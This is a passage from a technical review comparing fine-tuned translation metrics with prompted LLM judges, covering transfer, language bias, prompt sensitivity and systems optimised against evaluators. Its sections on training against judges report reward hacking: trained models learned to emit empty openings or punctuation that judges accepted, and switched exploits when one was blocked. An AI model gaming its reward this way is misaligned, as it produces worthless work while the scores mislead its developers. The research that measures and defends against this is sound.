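Prompted judges have done better in some later comparisons. *M-Prometheus* (2025) cites work in which GEMBA-MQM, running on GPT-4, excelled at evaluating literary translation, where most metrics do poorly. But Prometheus 2, an open model fine-tuned as a general judge, was close to random on the same task. Cohere's *North Small Translate* (2026) compared evaluators on 24,000 segments in 10 languages, annotated internally, and found that prompted judges agreed with people better than xCOMET did. Because these annotations were internal, they are less likely than WMT's to have been in the judges' training data.

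Informal writing seems to be another weak point for fine-tuned metrics. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) gave translation systems instructions about the audience and purpose of a text. The instructions raised the translations' scores from a prompted judge but lowered their xCOMET scores in all five languages. The two evaluators disagreed in 21% to 50% of cases on conversations and social media posts, but in only about 10% on how-to guides and other formal texts. Disagreement alone does not show which evaluator was right, but when the researchers read examples, they found that COMET gave lower scores to better but more informal translations. The reference translations were also rather formal, which may have contributed to the lower scores.

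### Fine-tuned judges outside their own test sets

The transfer problem also arises in chat evaluation. Developers have fine-tuned open models as judges and reported that the models match GPT-4, but usually on test data built the same way as the training data. Huang and colleagues ran four such judges on one another's test sets and on MT-Bench, which contains multi-turn conversations. The table gives accuracy or agreement in percent, except for the Prometheus test, where it gives the Pearson correlation with the reference scores.

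| Judge | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.40 | 48.7 |
| PandaLM 7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.42 | 55.2 |
| Auto-J 13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.61 | 51.7 |
| Prometheus 13B | 54.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 | 0.86 | 53.2 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.74 | 66.9 |

On their own tests, JudgeLM comes close to GPT-4 and Prometheus beats it, but both fall well behind GPT-4 on the other tests. On MT-Bench, all four trail GPT-4 by at least 11 points.

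Some of these drops have little to do with shortcuts. JudgeLM and PandaLM learned to compare two answers, but the Prometheus test involves scoring a single answer. Prometheus learned to score single answers, so for the pairwise tests Huang and colleagues had it score each answer and compared the scores. A judge can fail at an unfamiliar format even if it recognises quality well. GPT-4 also produced the labels for the JudgeLM and Prometheus tests, which may favour GPT-4 as a judge on those tests.

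Their test of specific criteria is more informative. They asked judges to find invented facts in answers, summaries and dialogues. Auto-J was right in 53% to 63% of cases and GPT-4 in 72% to 85%. When they replaced the instruction about invented facts with Auto-J's ordinary prompt, Auto-J's accuracy hardly changed. It evidently gave much the same verdict whichever criterion was in the prompt.

Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had turned the judges into task-specific classifiers overfitted to their training data. To test this, they trained three new judges on the same data. Two used Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter chat model. One of these wrote out its verdict, and the other produced only a class or score. The third used DeBERTa, which is about 20 times smaller. All three scored between 81% and 83% on the JudgeLM test. On the Prometheus test, their scores correlated with one another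 at 0.95 or more, but with GPT-4's at only about 0.63. The training data therefore shaped the verdicts far more than the model's size or ability to write. This doesn't prove that the verdicts were based on spurious features, because three sound judges would also agree with one another.

Auto-J, the only one of the four original judges trained on human labels, transferred best to the other judges' test sets. Its labels may not be the reason, because it was also trained on both formats and was larger than JudgeLM and PandaLM. Still, if human scores were an especially rich source of shortcuts, one would expect the opposite result.

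In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) later separated the effect of unfamiliar answers from that of harder ones. They used problems with known solutions, including olympiad-style mathematics, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model. They trained some judges on answers from older, weaker models and others on answers from newer, stronger ones.

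On mathematics, every judge trained on the weaker models' answers was less accurate when assessing the stronger models' answers. Judges trained on the stronger models' answers did better on the same test, so part of the loss came from the training data, though stronger models may also make subtler mistakes. The judges also did worse on questions that were not in their training data, even when the answers came from the same models. These losses occurred even though the labels came from known solutions rather than human scores.

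Fine-tuning does not have to produce a narrow judge. In *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a judge on varied instructions, using about one part ordinary chat data to four parts judging data. They balanced the lengths of good and bad answers and tested each pair in both orders. The 32-billion-parameter judge scored 92.7 on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning, compared with 86.7 for prompted GPT-4o and 87.0 for the standard chat version of the same base model. It performed about as well as that chat version on two chat benchmarks, so it had kept its general abilities. Its largest gain was in reasoning, and its training data included many worked mathematical solutions, so RewardBench was not an entirely unfamiliar test. The result still favours the view that a judge's breadth depends on what its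 training data covers over the claim that tuning itself makes judges narrow.

### Prompted judges across 20 datasets

Prompted judges are not equally reliable on every task either. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, assembled 20 datasets with human judgments, called JUDGE-BENCH, and ran 11 general models on them. Where annotators chose between categories, the researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa. With $p_o$ as the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ as the share expected by chance,

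$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Spearman's rank correlation measures agreement on graded scores. The human column shows how well a single annotator agreed with the combined judgment of all annotators, where available.

| Dataset | Task | Measure | GPT-4o | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, natural | following instructions | kappa | 0.84 | – |
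| LLMBar, adversarial | following instructions, with an attractive wrong answer | kappa | 0.58 | – |
| QAGS | factual consistency of summaries | kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Topical Chat | quality of dialogue replies | kappa | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| DICES-990 | safety of conversations | kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |
| Recipe generation | quality of recipes | Spearman | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| WMT 2020, English–German | translation | Spearman | 0.63 | 0.81 |
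| WMT 2023, English–German | translation | Spearman | 0.22 | – |

GPT-4o averaged 0.28 on the categorical datasets and 0.50 on the graded ones. On summaries and recipes, it agreed with the annotators' combined judgment about as well as a single annotator did, or better, but on conversation safety it agreed less often than chance would predict. Worked examples and instructions to reason step by step did not help consistently.

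Low agreement may reflect missing knowledge, vague criteria or safety training that discourages a model from answering. The two LLMBar rows come closer to testing for a shortcut. All six models in the main comparison did worse on the adversarial set. GPT-4o kept much of its agreement, but the agreement of the open model Mixtral 8x7B fell from 0.54 to 0.06. A prompted judge can therefore depend heavily on a response's appearance, though stronger models seem to depend on it less.

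The same weakness may explain why, on graded datasets, every model agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features that language models also pick up, though they call this speculation. If they are right, testing judges against crowd workers' scores would make the judges look better than they are.

The two WMT rows show how much agreement can change within one task and language pair. Translations in 2023 may have been harder to tell apart, or the older scores may have been in GPT-4o's training data. The study shows that prompted judges are uneven, but it included no metric fine-tuned on these tasks, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuned metrics are more or less uneven.

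### Errors that span several sentences

Most translation metrics were trained on single sentences, so detecting errors that appear only across sentences is another unfamiliar task for them. In *MetaDocEval*, Dahan, Bawden and Yvon (2026) altered translations from English into French, Spanish and German and checked whether evaluators scored the original higher. Some changes were easy to see, such as a missing sentence. Others left each sentence acceptable on its own but made the document inconsistent, for example by switching between past tenses or replacing a repeated term with a synonym.

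The researchers scored each document in overlapping windows of one, three, six or nine sentences and averaged the scores. GEMBA-MQM scored the original higher than a version with a missing sentence in about 90% of cases with single sentences, 93% with windows of three and 75% with windows of nine. Some decline is expected because a missing sentence makes up less of a longer window, and other metrics declined too.

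Neither kind of evaluator was good at finding inconsistencies. With single sentences, CometKiwi preferred the original to the altered version in only 32% to 38% of cases, depending on the type of change. With nine sentences it reached 50% to 58%, barely better than chance. GEMBA-MQM improved from 55% to 65% on inconsistent terms when the window grew from one sentence to three, but fell to 36% on altered conjunctions in French with windows of nine. The measure counts identical scores as failures, so ties may partly explain results below 50%.

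Metrics that use a reference often scored higher for a reason unrelated to consistency. For inconsistent terms, the reference contained the original wording in 56% of cases and the replacement in under 5%, so a metric could score the original higher just because it matched the reference. Given one sentence at a time, COMET scored the original term higher in 64% of cases, although one sentence cannot reveal that a term is inconsistent with the rest of the document. With nine sentences, its accuracy fell to 56%.

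Dahan and colleagues ran GEMBA-MQM on GPT-4o mini, a smaller model than GEMBA-MQM's developers recommend, and note that a better prompt might help. Their test is therefore weak evidence about current judges, but it shows that a prompted judge can miss document-level errors even if it was never tuned on sentence-level scores.

### Scores in different languages

An evaluator's scores can shift between languages, as they can between sources, while its rankings within each language stay the same. These shifts distort averages across languages and decisions based on a fixed threshold.

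*XQ-MEval* (2026) tested metrics on translations into nine languages, matched by number of errors. GPT-4o inserted major errors into good translations of 102 English sentences, and native speakers rejected faulty insertions. The researchers then combined the errors to make translations with one to five errors each. Translations with the same number of errors should receive the same MQM penalty.

| Metric | Errors | French | German | Lao | Sinhala |
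|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 2 | 80.4 | 81.2 | 83.3 | 89.3 |
| COMET-22 | 4 | 69.7 | 70.9 | 74.6 | 82.8 |
| xCOMET-XL | 2 | 66.1 | 83.1 | 48.6 | 52.4 |
| xCOMET-XL | 4 | 40.4 | 66.1 | 27.0 | 26.9 |

COMET gave Sinhala translations with four major errors a higher average score than French ones with two. xCOMET gave Lao and Sinhala the harshest scores, so even closely related metrics can err in opposite directions. In a smaller test on Chinese, Spanish and Japanese, the scores of prompted GEMBA-MQM and of ReMedy, a fine-tuned language model, also varied substantially between languages. The errors are artificial and differ between languages, so small score differences may reflect real differences in severity, but a gap as large as the one between French and Sinhala is unlikely to.

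*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) compared four reward models with four prompted judges, one of which had extra training for judging. Each scored the same chat answers, which professionals had translated, along with the questions, from English into 22 languages. The prompted judges' average scores differed between languages by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a scale of 1 to 5, with Hindi and Hebrew near the top and Italian, French and Spanish near the bottom. The reward models showed a similar order, and their scores tended to be higher for languages with a smaller share of web text (rank correlation −0.81). For two newer judges, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3-32B, the averages differed between languages by 0.55 to 1.28 points.

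The usual accuracy test misses this problem because it compares answers in the same language. One reward model chose the better answer in 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian ones. But with the same safety threshold for both languages, it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. GPT-4.1 mini's acceptance rates differed by up to 20 percentage points between languages. The evidence does not suggest that prompting avoids this bias, although reward models had the largest gaps.

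The cause is uncertain. The reward models gave higher scores in languages where the text was less predictable to their backbones, which seems to contradict the earlier finding that judges favour predictable text. But within a single language, less predictable chat answers usually received lower scores. The two findings are compatible if a model gives familiar wording higher scores within a language but scores more leniently in languages it handles less well. Language still predicted the scores after the researchers controlled for predictability, so predictability cannot fully explain them.

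Other work finds inconsistent verdicts as well as shifted scales. The review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites a test in which prompted judges assessed the same content in several languages. Their agreement with themselves across languages averaged only about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (2026), GPT-5 mini's rankings became unstable across Finno-Ugric languages, although the quality of the generated conversations may also have varied across those languages.

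Developers can correct part of the scale problem without retraining. *XQ-MEval* subtracts each language's average score and divides by its standard deviation, which raised COMET's system-level tau over nine languages from 0.89 to 0.93. For chat answers, a separate adjustment for each language reduced the gap in acceptance rates by 61% on average. These corrections require identifying the language, which can fail on mixed text. When Zhou, Resck and colleagues wrapped Hindi content in English, a language detector labelled 44% of the prompts as English, and the acceptance rate rose from 50% to 75%.

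## Systems optimised against the evaluator

Developers use evaluators to build systems as well as to compare finished ones. In re-ranking, a system generates several candidate translations for each source, and a program keeps the one with the highest score. In minimum Bayes risk decoding, a metric compares the candidates with one another, and the program keeps the one most similar to the rest on average. Developers can also train the system, either on pairs of translations ranked by the evaluator or by reinforcement learning with the evaluator's score as the reward.

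All these methods favour whatever raises the score, whether or not it improves the translation. An evaluator that agrees well with annotators on ordinary translations can therefore be unreliable on translations that a developer used it to select.

### How selection exposes a shortcut

Suppose a metric measures quality perfectly but then subtracts one point for every word. A system generates four translations of the same source, in this order:

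| Candidate | Length in words | Human score | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| 2 | 44 | 90 | 46 |
| 3 | 30 | 78 | 48 |
| 4 | 20 | 70 | 50 |

If the system generates only the first candidate, its output has a human score of 80. If it generates two and keeps the one the metric scores higher, the human score rises to 90. With three candidates it falls to 78, and with four to 70, although the metric's score for the chosen translation rises every time. A larger pool is more likely to contain a translation that the metric scores highly because it is short, not because it is good.

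Selection also distorts comparisons between systems. Suppose system X picks the best of four in this way and system Y uses its first attempt. The metric gives X 50 points and Y 40, while annotators give X 70 and Y 80. Another metric, which adds a point for every word, would rank the two systems correctly, giving X 90 and Y 120. Its length bias is just as strong, but nobody has used it to select translations. If a developer did, a padded fifth candidate of 70 words with a human score of 75 would get 145 points and beat the best translation, which gets 134.

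### Metric-tuned systems at WMT25

Selection of this kind was common among the 36 teams that entered the 2025 translation task. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) reports that 11 teams used minimum Bayes risk decoding and nine mentioned using quality estimation separately. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system built with preference tuning, came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair. Annotators placed it considerably lower than the top systems, and the overall winner was Gemini 2.5 Pro.

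The English–Czech scores in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* show how far the evaluators disagreed. Laniqo, one of the systems in the table, used minimum Bayes risk decoding and quality estimation. MetricX-24 predicts error penalties, so scores closer to zero are better.

| System | CometKiwi-XL | xCOMET-XL | MetricX-24 | GEMBA on GPT-4.1 | GEMBA on Command A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
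| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.658 | 0.639 | −5.5 | 89.4 | 83.7 |
| Laniqo | 0.643 | 0.608 | −6.5 | 69.9 | 67.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.633 | 0.574 | −6.2 | 91.5 | 83.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.630 | 0.576 | −6.6 | 89.7 | 84.2 |

All three fine-tuned metrics put Laniqo ahead of GPT-4.1, while both prompted judges put GPT-4.1 ahead by 17 to 20 points. The human evaluation supports the judges' low scores for Laniqo, which ranked between 12th and 17th in its best language pair. GPT-4.1 was scoring its own translations as one of the judges, but the other judge, Command A, found a similar gap.

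Lavie and colleagues tested whether translation systems tuned to a metric had lowered the metrics' agreement with annotators. A metric is likely to overrate systems that were trained to score well on it. They therefore recalculated system-level agreement using only systems that were very unlikely to have been tuned this way, mainly general language models and public translation services. They do not name the systems they left out. The figures are averages over the 14 language pairs with reference translations, and the changes were calculated from unrounded scores. TASER-No-Ref prompts OpenAI's reasoning model o3 without showing it a reference.

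| Evaluator | Kind | All systems | Selected systems | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | fine-tuned metric | 0.709 | 0.770 | +0.060 |
| MetricX-25 | fine-tuned metric | 0.711 | 0.756 | +0.045 |
| CometKiwi-22 | fine-tuned metric | 0.526 | 0.551 | +0.025 |
| Candidate-only sentinel | fine-tuned, restricted | 0.572 | 0.684 | +0.112 |
| GEMBA-V2 | prompted judge | 0.811 | 0.819 | +0.008 |
| TASER-No-Ref | prompted judge | 0.833 | 0.836 | +0.003 |
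| GPT-4.1 | prompted judge | 0.849 | 0.840 | −0.009 |
| Command R7B | prompted judge | 0.568 | 0.478 | −0.090 |
| chrF | character overlap | 0.789 | 0.786 | −0.003 |

Excluding the tuned systems improved agreement with annotators for every fine-tuned evaluator that reads the translation. COMET-22 trailed GPT-4.1 by 0.140 with those systems included and by 0.070 without them, so they accounted for about half of the original gap.

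Developers have little reason to tune a system to a metric that doesn't use the source, so the sentinel's large gain probably has another cause. The sentinel was trained on the same kind of human scores as COMET, so the two probably share shortcuts, and a system that exploits COMET's will also get inflated scores from the sentinel. MetricX-25 also showed a gain, although it was new that year and few teams can have trained against it. Both gains fit the score-pool view, and the sentinel's also suggests that some of what the tuned systems exploited can be detected from the translation alone.

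CometKiwi gained less than the other fine-tuned metrics in the table, although the organisers had supplied its scores with the training data and some teams used it to filter their training data. Most of its poor agreement must therefore have a cause other than optimisation against it.

Of the 12 general models that the organisers ran as judges, five gained agreement and seven lost it. The seven larger models barely changed, by between −0.009 and +0.019. All five models with 8 billion parameters or fewer lost agreement, from 0.004 for Mistral 7B to 0.090 for Command R7B. Targeting can't explain these losses, but the remaining systems may have been harder for weak judges to rank. All 12 models also competed as translation systems, so the judges' own translations probably made up a larger share of the smaller set.

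#### What the stable scores mean

Strong prompted judges may have been stable because few teams optimised against them, rather than because they resist optimisation. chrF was just as stable, although a developer could easily train a system to exploit it. Lavie and colleagues say such metrics are stable because developers are unlikely to use them as targets today. The same explanation works for the judges if teams had mostly tuned their systems to fine-tuned metrics.

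The analysis therefore shows which evaluators teams had targeted, and that metrics with similar training also performed worse. It does not show how GPT-4.1's agreement would change if many teams optimised against that model. Lavie and colleagues advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric that played a part in its training. This advice applies to both kinds of evaluator.

### Prompted judges become targets

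WMT had planned to base its 2025 automatic ranking on a panel of prompted judges to reduce metric bias, but the ranking it published combined two GEMBA judges with three fine-tuned metrics. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* still warns that developers may have used prompted judges to optimise their systems, and notes that some participants had used GEMBA directly as a reward model. For 2026, WMT planned to have people evaluate all submissions except obviously broken ones, and not to release a preliminary automatic ranking.

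A judge can shape a system's output without any training. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, describe a system that translates each document eight times, each time trying to improve on the previous version. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the judge, then compares every pair of versions in both orders, and the system keeps the version with the best win-loss record. It does this for each of two translation models, and the judge chooses between the two winners.

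Before choosing this judge, Wu and colleagues tested evaluators on translations from the 2025 task. For each source, they drew eight translations at random and compared each evaluator's ranking with the human ranking. The table gives Kendall's tau and how often the evaluator and the annotators ranked the same translation first, which would happen about 12.5% of the time by chance.

| Evaluator | Tau, English–Chinese | Tau, English–Russian | Best choice, English–Chinese | Best choice, English–Russian |
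|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.224 | 0.306 | 20.2% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.208 | 0.308 | 19.7% | 36.0% |
| MetricX-24 XXL | 0.023 | 0.064 | 18.2% | 17.5% |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 15.2% | 11.0% |

The judges ranked the translations much better than the metrics did, although they were only slightly better at picking the best Chinese translation. The translations came from the same competition that Lavie and colleagues analysed, and the comparison did not exclude systems tuned to metrics. Some of the metrics' weakness may therefore come from that tuning. The judges also compared translations directly, whereas the metrics scored them one at a time.

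If other teams copy this method, systems will be optimised against the judges as they are against the metrics. A score from Gemini 3.5 Flash is already poor evidence of this system's quality, because the system outputs translations that Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred.

Developers also train on judges' scores. *Translate-R1* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which a prompted Qwen3.5 model grades translations and summaries. For summaries, fixed rules limit what the judge can reward. A summary gets zero if it copies more than half of its sentences from the source. If it is more than twice as long as the reference, the program multiplies its score by

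$$e^{-0.5(r-2)}$$

where *r* is the ratio of the two lengths. A summary three times as long as the reference therefore keeps about 61% of its score. The stated purpose of these rules is to avoid wasting computation on bad outputs, but they also make copying and padding less profitable.

### Training against a prompted judge

Reasoning tasks provide direct evidence of what such training can do. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a model to answer questions, using Qwen2.5-72B as a prompted judge. The judge received the question, a reference answer and the model's response, and decided whether the response matched the reference. During training, the model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model had learned to write only a generic opening that announced a solution, and the judge kept marking these responses as correct.

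Zhao and colleagues then gave ten empty responses, some only a punctuation mark or a blank, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. The table shows how often each judge accepted them. The last column gives Cohen's kappa between each judge and people on 500 ordinary responses.

| Judge | Fine-tuned to check answers | Average accepted | Highest rate | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
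| Qwen2.5-72B | no | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | no | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | no | 12.4% | 57.7% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | no | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Multi-sub RM | yes | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM-7B | yes, including empty openings | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |
| General-Verifier | yes | 9.7% | 87.0% | 0.70 |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, yet it accepted two thirds of the empty responses. Optimisation exposed this fault by making empty responses common. An ordinary test would not have revealed it, because ordinary responses are rarely empty.

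Two of the fine-tuned judges, Multi-sub RM and Master-RM-7B, started from Qwen2.5-7B, so their rows show what fine-tuning changed. Multi-sub RM was trained on 160,000 responses graded by Qwen2.5-72B. This cut the acceptance rate from 12.6% to 1.1%, even though Qwen2.5-72B itself accepts most empty responses. For Master-RM-7B, Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 negative examples. They had GPT-4o mini write step-by-step solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled it incorrect. This nearly removed the fault without making the judge too strict on ordinary responses. The ten test responses did not appear in the new examples, so the judge had not memorised them.

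These results contradict the score-pool view's prediction that optimisation causes trouble mainly when the evaluator is a fine-tuned metric. They support the own-shortcuts view, since a prompted judge had an exploitable fault that did not come from fine-tuning on the task. The remedy supports the coverage view, because fine-tuning helped once the data included correctly labelled empty responses. But greater ability did not reliably help. Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters combined fairly low acceptance rates with good accuracy, but acceptance rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

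The experiment shows that a prompted judge can be exploited. It does not show whether one would withstand optimisation better than COMET on translations, because the judge gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether an answer matched a reference, and the fine-tuned judges learned mainly from another model's verdicts.

#### When fine-tuning makes exploitation easier

A later study complicates the case for fine-tuning. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on mathematics problems against seven judges and recorded which faults it exploited. They reasoned that a fault matters only if the model produces the faulty response and the judge accepts it. They call the expected number of rewards per training step the fault's exposure:

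$$\text{exposure}=N\times p\times \text{FPR}$$

Here *N* is the number of responses per step (256), *p* is the share of responses that contain the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate, the share of problems on which it accepts the pattern. A pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time but that appears in only 1% of responses has an exposure of about 2.3. A pattern that it accepts 60% of the time and that appears in 3% of responses has an exposure of about 4.6, so the model should exploit it sooner.

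The model exploited a fault in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. A list of a judge's weaknesses is therefore not enough to predict what will go wrong, which also depends on the system being trained.

One of the judges was a fine-tuned version of another, so the two can be compared directly. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary responses, at 97.9% against 93.3%. On hard problems, however, the model exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one of three. The fine-tuned judge accepted two of the empty patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, compared with 13% and 37% for the original.

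Whether a judge had been fine-tuned was a poor guide to how well it resisted exploitation. xVerify, another small model trained to check answers, accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, and the model optimised against it never exploited it. The most vulnerable judge was a prompted mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, while the newer prompted Qwen3.6-35B accepted essentially one pattern.

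To study exploitation, Lyu and colleagues had to make it more likely. They planted the empty patterns in the model's earlier training data, where they made up about a quarter of the examples in the main runs. Control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation within 300 steps. With only two patterns planted, at 3% to 3.8% of the data, the model still exploited one in all six runs. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where an accepted empty response is often the only one in its group to earn a reward and so has a large effect on training.

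In four runs, Lyu and colleagues used a fixed rule to reject one pattern, and each time the model learned to exploit another. Fine-tuning a judge to reject known exploits will therefore help only as far as the judge learns to reject similar ones too. Master-RM-7B generalised to the ten empty responses that Zhao and colleagues tried, but a model trained against a judge can try many more.

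## Prompt wording, answer order and self-preference

Unlike COMET, many prompted judges take instructions, compare two answers at once and can write answers themselves. Their verdicts can change with the wording of the prompt, the order of the two answers and whether the judge wrote one of them.

An effect of prompt wording, answer order or self-preference is a shortcut only if it helps a judge agree with annotators on ordinary data but not on balanced data. It may instead be noise, which shifts scores in no consistent direction. It can also be a confound, which makes judges look better or worse than fine-tuned metrics for reasons unrelated to training on human assessments.

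### Prompt wording

A judge is sensitive to wording if it gives different verdicts on the same texts when the user rephrases the instructions. Researchers measure this by running several prompts with the same model and texts, then comparing how closely the verdicts from each prompt match the annotators' judgments.

*PrExMe* (Leiter and Eger, 2024) tested more than 720 prompt templates for open models that score translations and summaries. According to the summary in *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), even seemingly minor changes to the prompt or output format could alter a metric's behaviour. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024; not the 2026 study of the same name) tested judges on answers to trivia questions. The task was so simple that individual people agreed with the majority verdict 98.5% of the time. The judges were still sensitive to the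 length and quality of the prompt, and many sometimes rejected an answer that matched the reference answer word for word.

Popov and colleagues measured the effect in translation with a more recent model, GPT-5.2. They had three professional linguists independently mark errors in two Russian translations of each of 300 English passages from WMT, using RATE, a scheme with five levels of severity. They used two linguists' annotations as the standard and compared the third's with it to measure how well a professional agrees. The table shows how well GPT-5.2 found the same errors under different instructions (F1, in percent) and how often it chose the better of the two translations.

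| Instructions | Error detection | Better translation chosen |
|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-MQM, with its worked examples | 27.0 | 60.7% |
| GEMBA-ESA, with its worked examples | 27.3 | 60.7% |
| UMB-v5, a long specification | 30.0 | 55.0% |
| Full RATE guidelines | 31.2 | 58.3% |
| MQM guidelines | 31.4 | 63.0% |
| Brief RATE instructions | 34.2 | 59.7% |
| Error span annotation guidelines | 35.5 | 59.3% |
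| Full RATE guidelines with short sample errors | 39.3 | 56.7% |
| Third linguist, for comparison | 45.5 | 75.3% |

The best prompt scored 46% higher on error detection than the worst. Even without the two GEMBA prompts, the only ones with worked examples, scores ranged from 30.0 to 39.3. Scores for choosing the better translation varied less, and with 300 pairs a difference of a few points may be due to chance. The prompt that was best at finding errors was second worst at choosing the better translation.

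More detail in the prompt didn't reliably help. Without the sample errors, the full RATE guidelines did worse than the brief version. The RATE prompts may have had an advantage because they describe the scheme the linguists followed. But the brief RATE prompt also found errors better than the MQM prompt did on data that other annotators had marked under MQM.

Popov and colleagues then added worked examples to the best prompt. Error detection improved when the examples used annotations that several linguists had discussed and agreed on, but fell from 39.3 to 37.0 when they used WMT's ordinary annotations. The WMT annotators had found only about 12% of the errors that the linguists marked, so their examples may have taught the judge to overlook errors. If so, a judge can pick up a fault from human assessments through its prompt, although the effect here was small.

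#### One prompt is one draw from a family

GPT-5.2 needs a prompt to act as an evaluator, and each prompt produces a slightly different evaluator. An experiment with one prompt tests only one of these evaluators, but readers usually apply its result to the model, or to prompted judges in general. A finished metric such as COMET does not vary in this way, although training from another random starting point or on another sample of human scores would have produced a somewhat different COMET.

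The choice of prompt can determine which of the two kinds of evaluator performs better in a comparison. Popov and colleagues also tested the newer GPT-5.4 and the fine-tuned metric xCOMET-XXL on the same translations.

| Evaluator | Error detection | Better translation chosen |
|---|---|---|
| xCOMET-XXL | 24.3 | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4, error span annotation guidelines | 36.2 | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.4, GEMBA-MQM | 31.3 | 58.7% |
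| GPT-5.4, MQM guidelines | 32.8 | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.4, ORBIT-SC | 48.7 | 67.0% |

Whether GPT-5.4 was better than the fine-tuned metric xCOMET-XXL at choosing between translations depended on the prompt. It did worse than the metric with the error span annotation guidelines, about as well with GEMBA-MQM, and clearly better with ORBIT-SC. Popov and colleagues developed ORBIT-SC on this same language pair, so its lead may be somewhat too large. GPT-5.4 was better than xCOMET-XXL at finding errors with any of these prompts.

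Prompt wording is thus a confound in comparisons of prompted judges with fine-tuned metrics. A badly worded prompt can create a shortcut, as the "locale convention" category did in an early version of GEMBA-MQM, but the wording isn't itself a shortcut because it is not a feature of the texts.

Choosing a prompt for its agreement with annotators is also a weak form of fitting to human scores. Picking the best of 720 templates conveys at most about 9.5 bits (log₂ 720) of information about those scores. That is far too little to teach a judge which source texts are hard to translate, but the selection can still favour a prompt whose mistakes happen to suit the test data.

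#### Output format

The form of the requested answer also affects a judge's verdict. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*. Gemma 3 12B gave two matching descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked to classify them as similar or not.

To find where such differences arise, one study traced the internal connections that influence a verdict in five open models. It ran each model on pairs of inputs that deserved opposite ratings, then restored the original values of a few connections at a time and measured how much of the original verdict returned. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring 200 or fewer connections recovered nearly all of the verdict.

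The models used the same group of components in their middle and later layers for the rating and classification versions of a task, but separate components near the output. Disabling the shared group destroyed the models' ability to judge. In four of the five models, it harmed factual knowledge no more than disabling a random group of the same size.

Feldhus and colleagues conclude that these models form a single judgment and then convert it unreliably into the requested format. If so, the models may judge better than a poor result in one format suggests. The models had 7 to 27 billion parameters and none of the tasks was translation, so this conclusion may not apply to GPT-5.4 as a translation judge.

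Coarse scales lose information in a similar way. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60% probability of deserving 4 points and a 40% probability of deserving 5, and gives another answer 60% for 4 points and 40% for 3. It awards both answers 4 points, although their expected scores are 4.4 and 3.6. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, have the judge use a finer scale and then average the possible scores *s* by their probabilities:

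$$S=\sum_s s\,P(s)$$

With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, single scores and direct comparisons contradicted each other in 23.3% of cases. The new method, which requires no further training, reduced this to 14.9%. It also addresses the ties that lower judges' agreement on single segments.

A judge's total score may not match the errors it lists. *MITRA-Swarm* (2026) describes a translation system in which a judge lists errors and reports a total score. When a program recalculated the score from the listed errors, it got a different result for 96.4% of items, and the average gap was about 16 points. Two research teams could run the same judge on the same texts and publish quite different scores, depending on which number they used.

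### Answer order

Position bias is a preference for an answer because of its place in the prompt. The usual way to detect it is a swap test, in which the judge compares the same two answers once in each order. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) defines a position flip as a change in the judge's preferred answer after the swap.

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders, with these results:

| Judge's choice | Pairs |
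|---|---|
| The same answer in both orders | 70 |
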